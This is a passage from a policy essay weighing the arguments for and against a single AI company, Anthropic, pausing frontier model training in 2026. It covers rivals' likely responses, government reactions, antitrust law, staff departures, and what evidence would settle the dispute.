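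Karnofsky thinks a pause by one developer alone could be right in several plausible futures, depending on the evidence of danger and the political climate, and has described some of them in a private document. But he opposes promising one in advance. Because the old policy tied a pause to certain capability thresholds, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had crossed them. GovAI also lists this perverse incentive among the reasons for the policy change. It is a good argument against pledging to pause automatically, but a weak one against pausing without a pledge, as Anthropic did for six weeks in November.

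Karnofsky's view of rivals looks less secure than it did in 2025. By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed a slower pace. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, Axios reported. His colleague Leo Gao had already written, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These people sound much more reluctant to race than the ones Karnofsky described. But his argument requires only one capable company eager to continue, and he allowed that attitudes could change.

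Karnofsky also offers a reason why rivals might copy Anthropic's safety policies but not a pause. At Open Philanthropy, he saw campaigners persuade food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. The promise was cheap, and once some companies had made it, others quickly followed. He expects AI companies to accept safety measures in the same way if the measures don't make them lose the race, as a long pause would.

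### The case that others would respond

People who favour a pause by one developer mostly hope to change what rivals and governments do, and care less about the few months a rival would need to catch up. One proposal from the summer of 2026 would have Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put everything into safety, let outsiders verify the pause and ask the other labs to join. Its supporters think that Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies could not gain much ground in that time, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be under great pressure to follow. Google DeepMind's Hassabis, for example, had said at Davos that he would favour a pause if everyone joined, though he could fairly say that a pause by Anthropic alone does not meet that condition.

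The best precedent for government attention is Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. Afterwards, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. Anthropic had given up only some sales and kept the model for its own research, so a real pause might get far more attention. But outsiders could check that Mythos was dangerous by looking at the software flaws it found. A company that stopped because it feared losing control of a future model would have much less evidence to show them.

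In a fictional news report published around April Fools' Day 2026, Anthropic indefinitely stops training new models but keeps selling its existing ones. AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in market value within two days, more politicians support a moratorium on data centres, and five governments call for emergency negotiations. The story isn't evidence that any of this would happen. Its author meant only to show that a pause might have large effects. He or she later conceded that the governments responded implausibly fast, and put the chance of adequate regulation below 50%.

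Even in this favorable scenario, no rival stops. OpenAI invites Anthropic's staff to apply for jobs, Google asks for more information, and Musk makes a joke. The story therefore supports a pause only if governments respond strongly enough to restrain the companies that continue.

The market reaction is believable, but its political effect is hard to predict. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, as did a third of American wealth, a record. A sudden market fall might make politicians take the danger seriously, but it might also make them beg the remaining companies to keep building.

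Critics of the story objected that its fictional Anthropic gives the public almost no evidence of danger. OpenAI's board failed in the same way when it dismissed Altman for a lack of candour without publishing proof. One critic sketched a more convincing sequence, in which Anthropic first tries every fix it can think of, then has METR and the UK's AI Security Institute review the evidence, and finally shows other labs that their models have the same fault. That would take much longer to prepare, but it would address Karnofsky's worry about looking alarmist.

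Felstead (2026), an outside legal scholar, argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that one lab's pause would accomplish little. He points to a 2023 open letter that asked every lab to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and no lab paused. But no leading lab had offered to go first, so the letter is poor evidence about what would happen if one did.

His legal analysis is more favourable to pausing alone. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a court might treat a joint pause as an illegal agreement to restrict output, whatever its purpose. A company that decides on its own to stop has made no such agreement. If others then independently made the same decision under public pressure, they would face little legal difficulty either. Until Congress or the regulators act, a series of independent pauses may therefore be legally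 safer than the coordinated pause Anthropic says it prefers.

### What the pausing company might lose

The most common objection to stopping is that a company that fell behind would lose income and influence, and could then do less for safety. This is a strong argument against a permanent stop. But Anthropic could afford to stop training for a few months, and it would stay at the front if it resumed before anyone caught up. Its influence might even grow, because a company that has just given up income is harder to accuse of hype.

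Karnofsky expects that staff would leave a paused company for companies still training new models. Rivals would benefit both from gaining those researchers and from the paused company losing them. But a company that keeps training models can lose staff too. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced in September that he was leaving and warned that AI could kill everyone, Axios reported. No one knows how many people would leave for each reason.

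Who leads the field could matter, because making advanced AI safe may be moderately hard, in which case a careful company would succeed where a careless one would fail. It would hardly matter who leads if the problem were easy, because a less careful company doesn't want to lose control of its own systems and would solve it too, or if it were so hard that Anthropic would also fail. Karnofsky assumes something like the middle case. He doesn't think humanity must choose between vastly better safety measures and near-certain disaster, and he gives roughly even odds that things will go well even if companies remain reckless. On that view, modest improvements by the leader would matter a good deal.

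Finally, a pause may work as a signal only once. If a company paused over a vague concern and resumed with little to show for it, people would take its next warning less seriously. Some who accept the case for pausing would therefore wait until researchers at more labs were worried. Their opponents reply that convincing evidence may come only when it is too late to act on it. Both arguments get stronger the longer Karnofsky's grey zone lasts, because an early pause becomes more likely to look foolish and waiting for proof becomes more dangerous.

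### What would change their minds

Neither side has said exactly what it would accept as a refutation, but the arguments imply some tests.

| Disputed fact | Would weaken the case for a lone pause | Would weaken the case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether rivals would follow | They keep to their schedules and recruit the paused company's staff | One delays its own training without having had an incident |
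| How fast a rival would catch up | It draws level within weeks and continues at full speed | It slows down once it has no leader to learn from |
| Whether governments would act | A pause backed by strong evidence leads only to hearings | They begin work on binding rules or an international agreement |
| Whether the new leader would be less careful | It weakens its safeguards once it is in front | Its safeguards prove as good as the old leader's |

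Anthropic's delay this winter could provide some evidence on the first of these. It is too short to provide much on the second, because a rival needs time to use up what it has already learned.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. If China needed a year to catch up, someone who cares most about staying ahead will want to protect that lead, while someone who cares most about making AI safe may want to use nearly all of it for safety work. Better estimates of China's speed would clarify the tradeoff but wouldn't settle which priority is right.

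Some critics also hold that it's wrong to build a technology that might kill everyone, even if someone else would build it anyway. They compare it to murder, which isn't acceptable just because someone else would otherwise kill the victim. This objection doesn't depend on how quickly other developers would catch up. Karnofsky accepts a weaker version of the principle. He agrees that racing would be wrong if AI were like littering, where everyone would be better off if people who thought alike all held back. He doesn't consider it wrong to race because he thinks his rivals don't think alike. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind do want to slow down, that weakens his moral defence more than his forecast.
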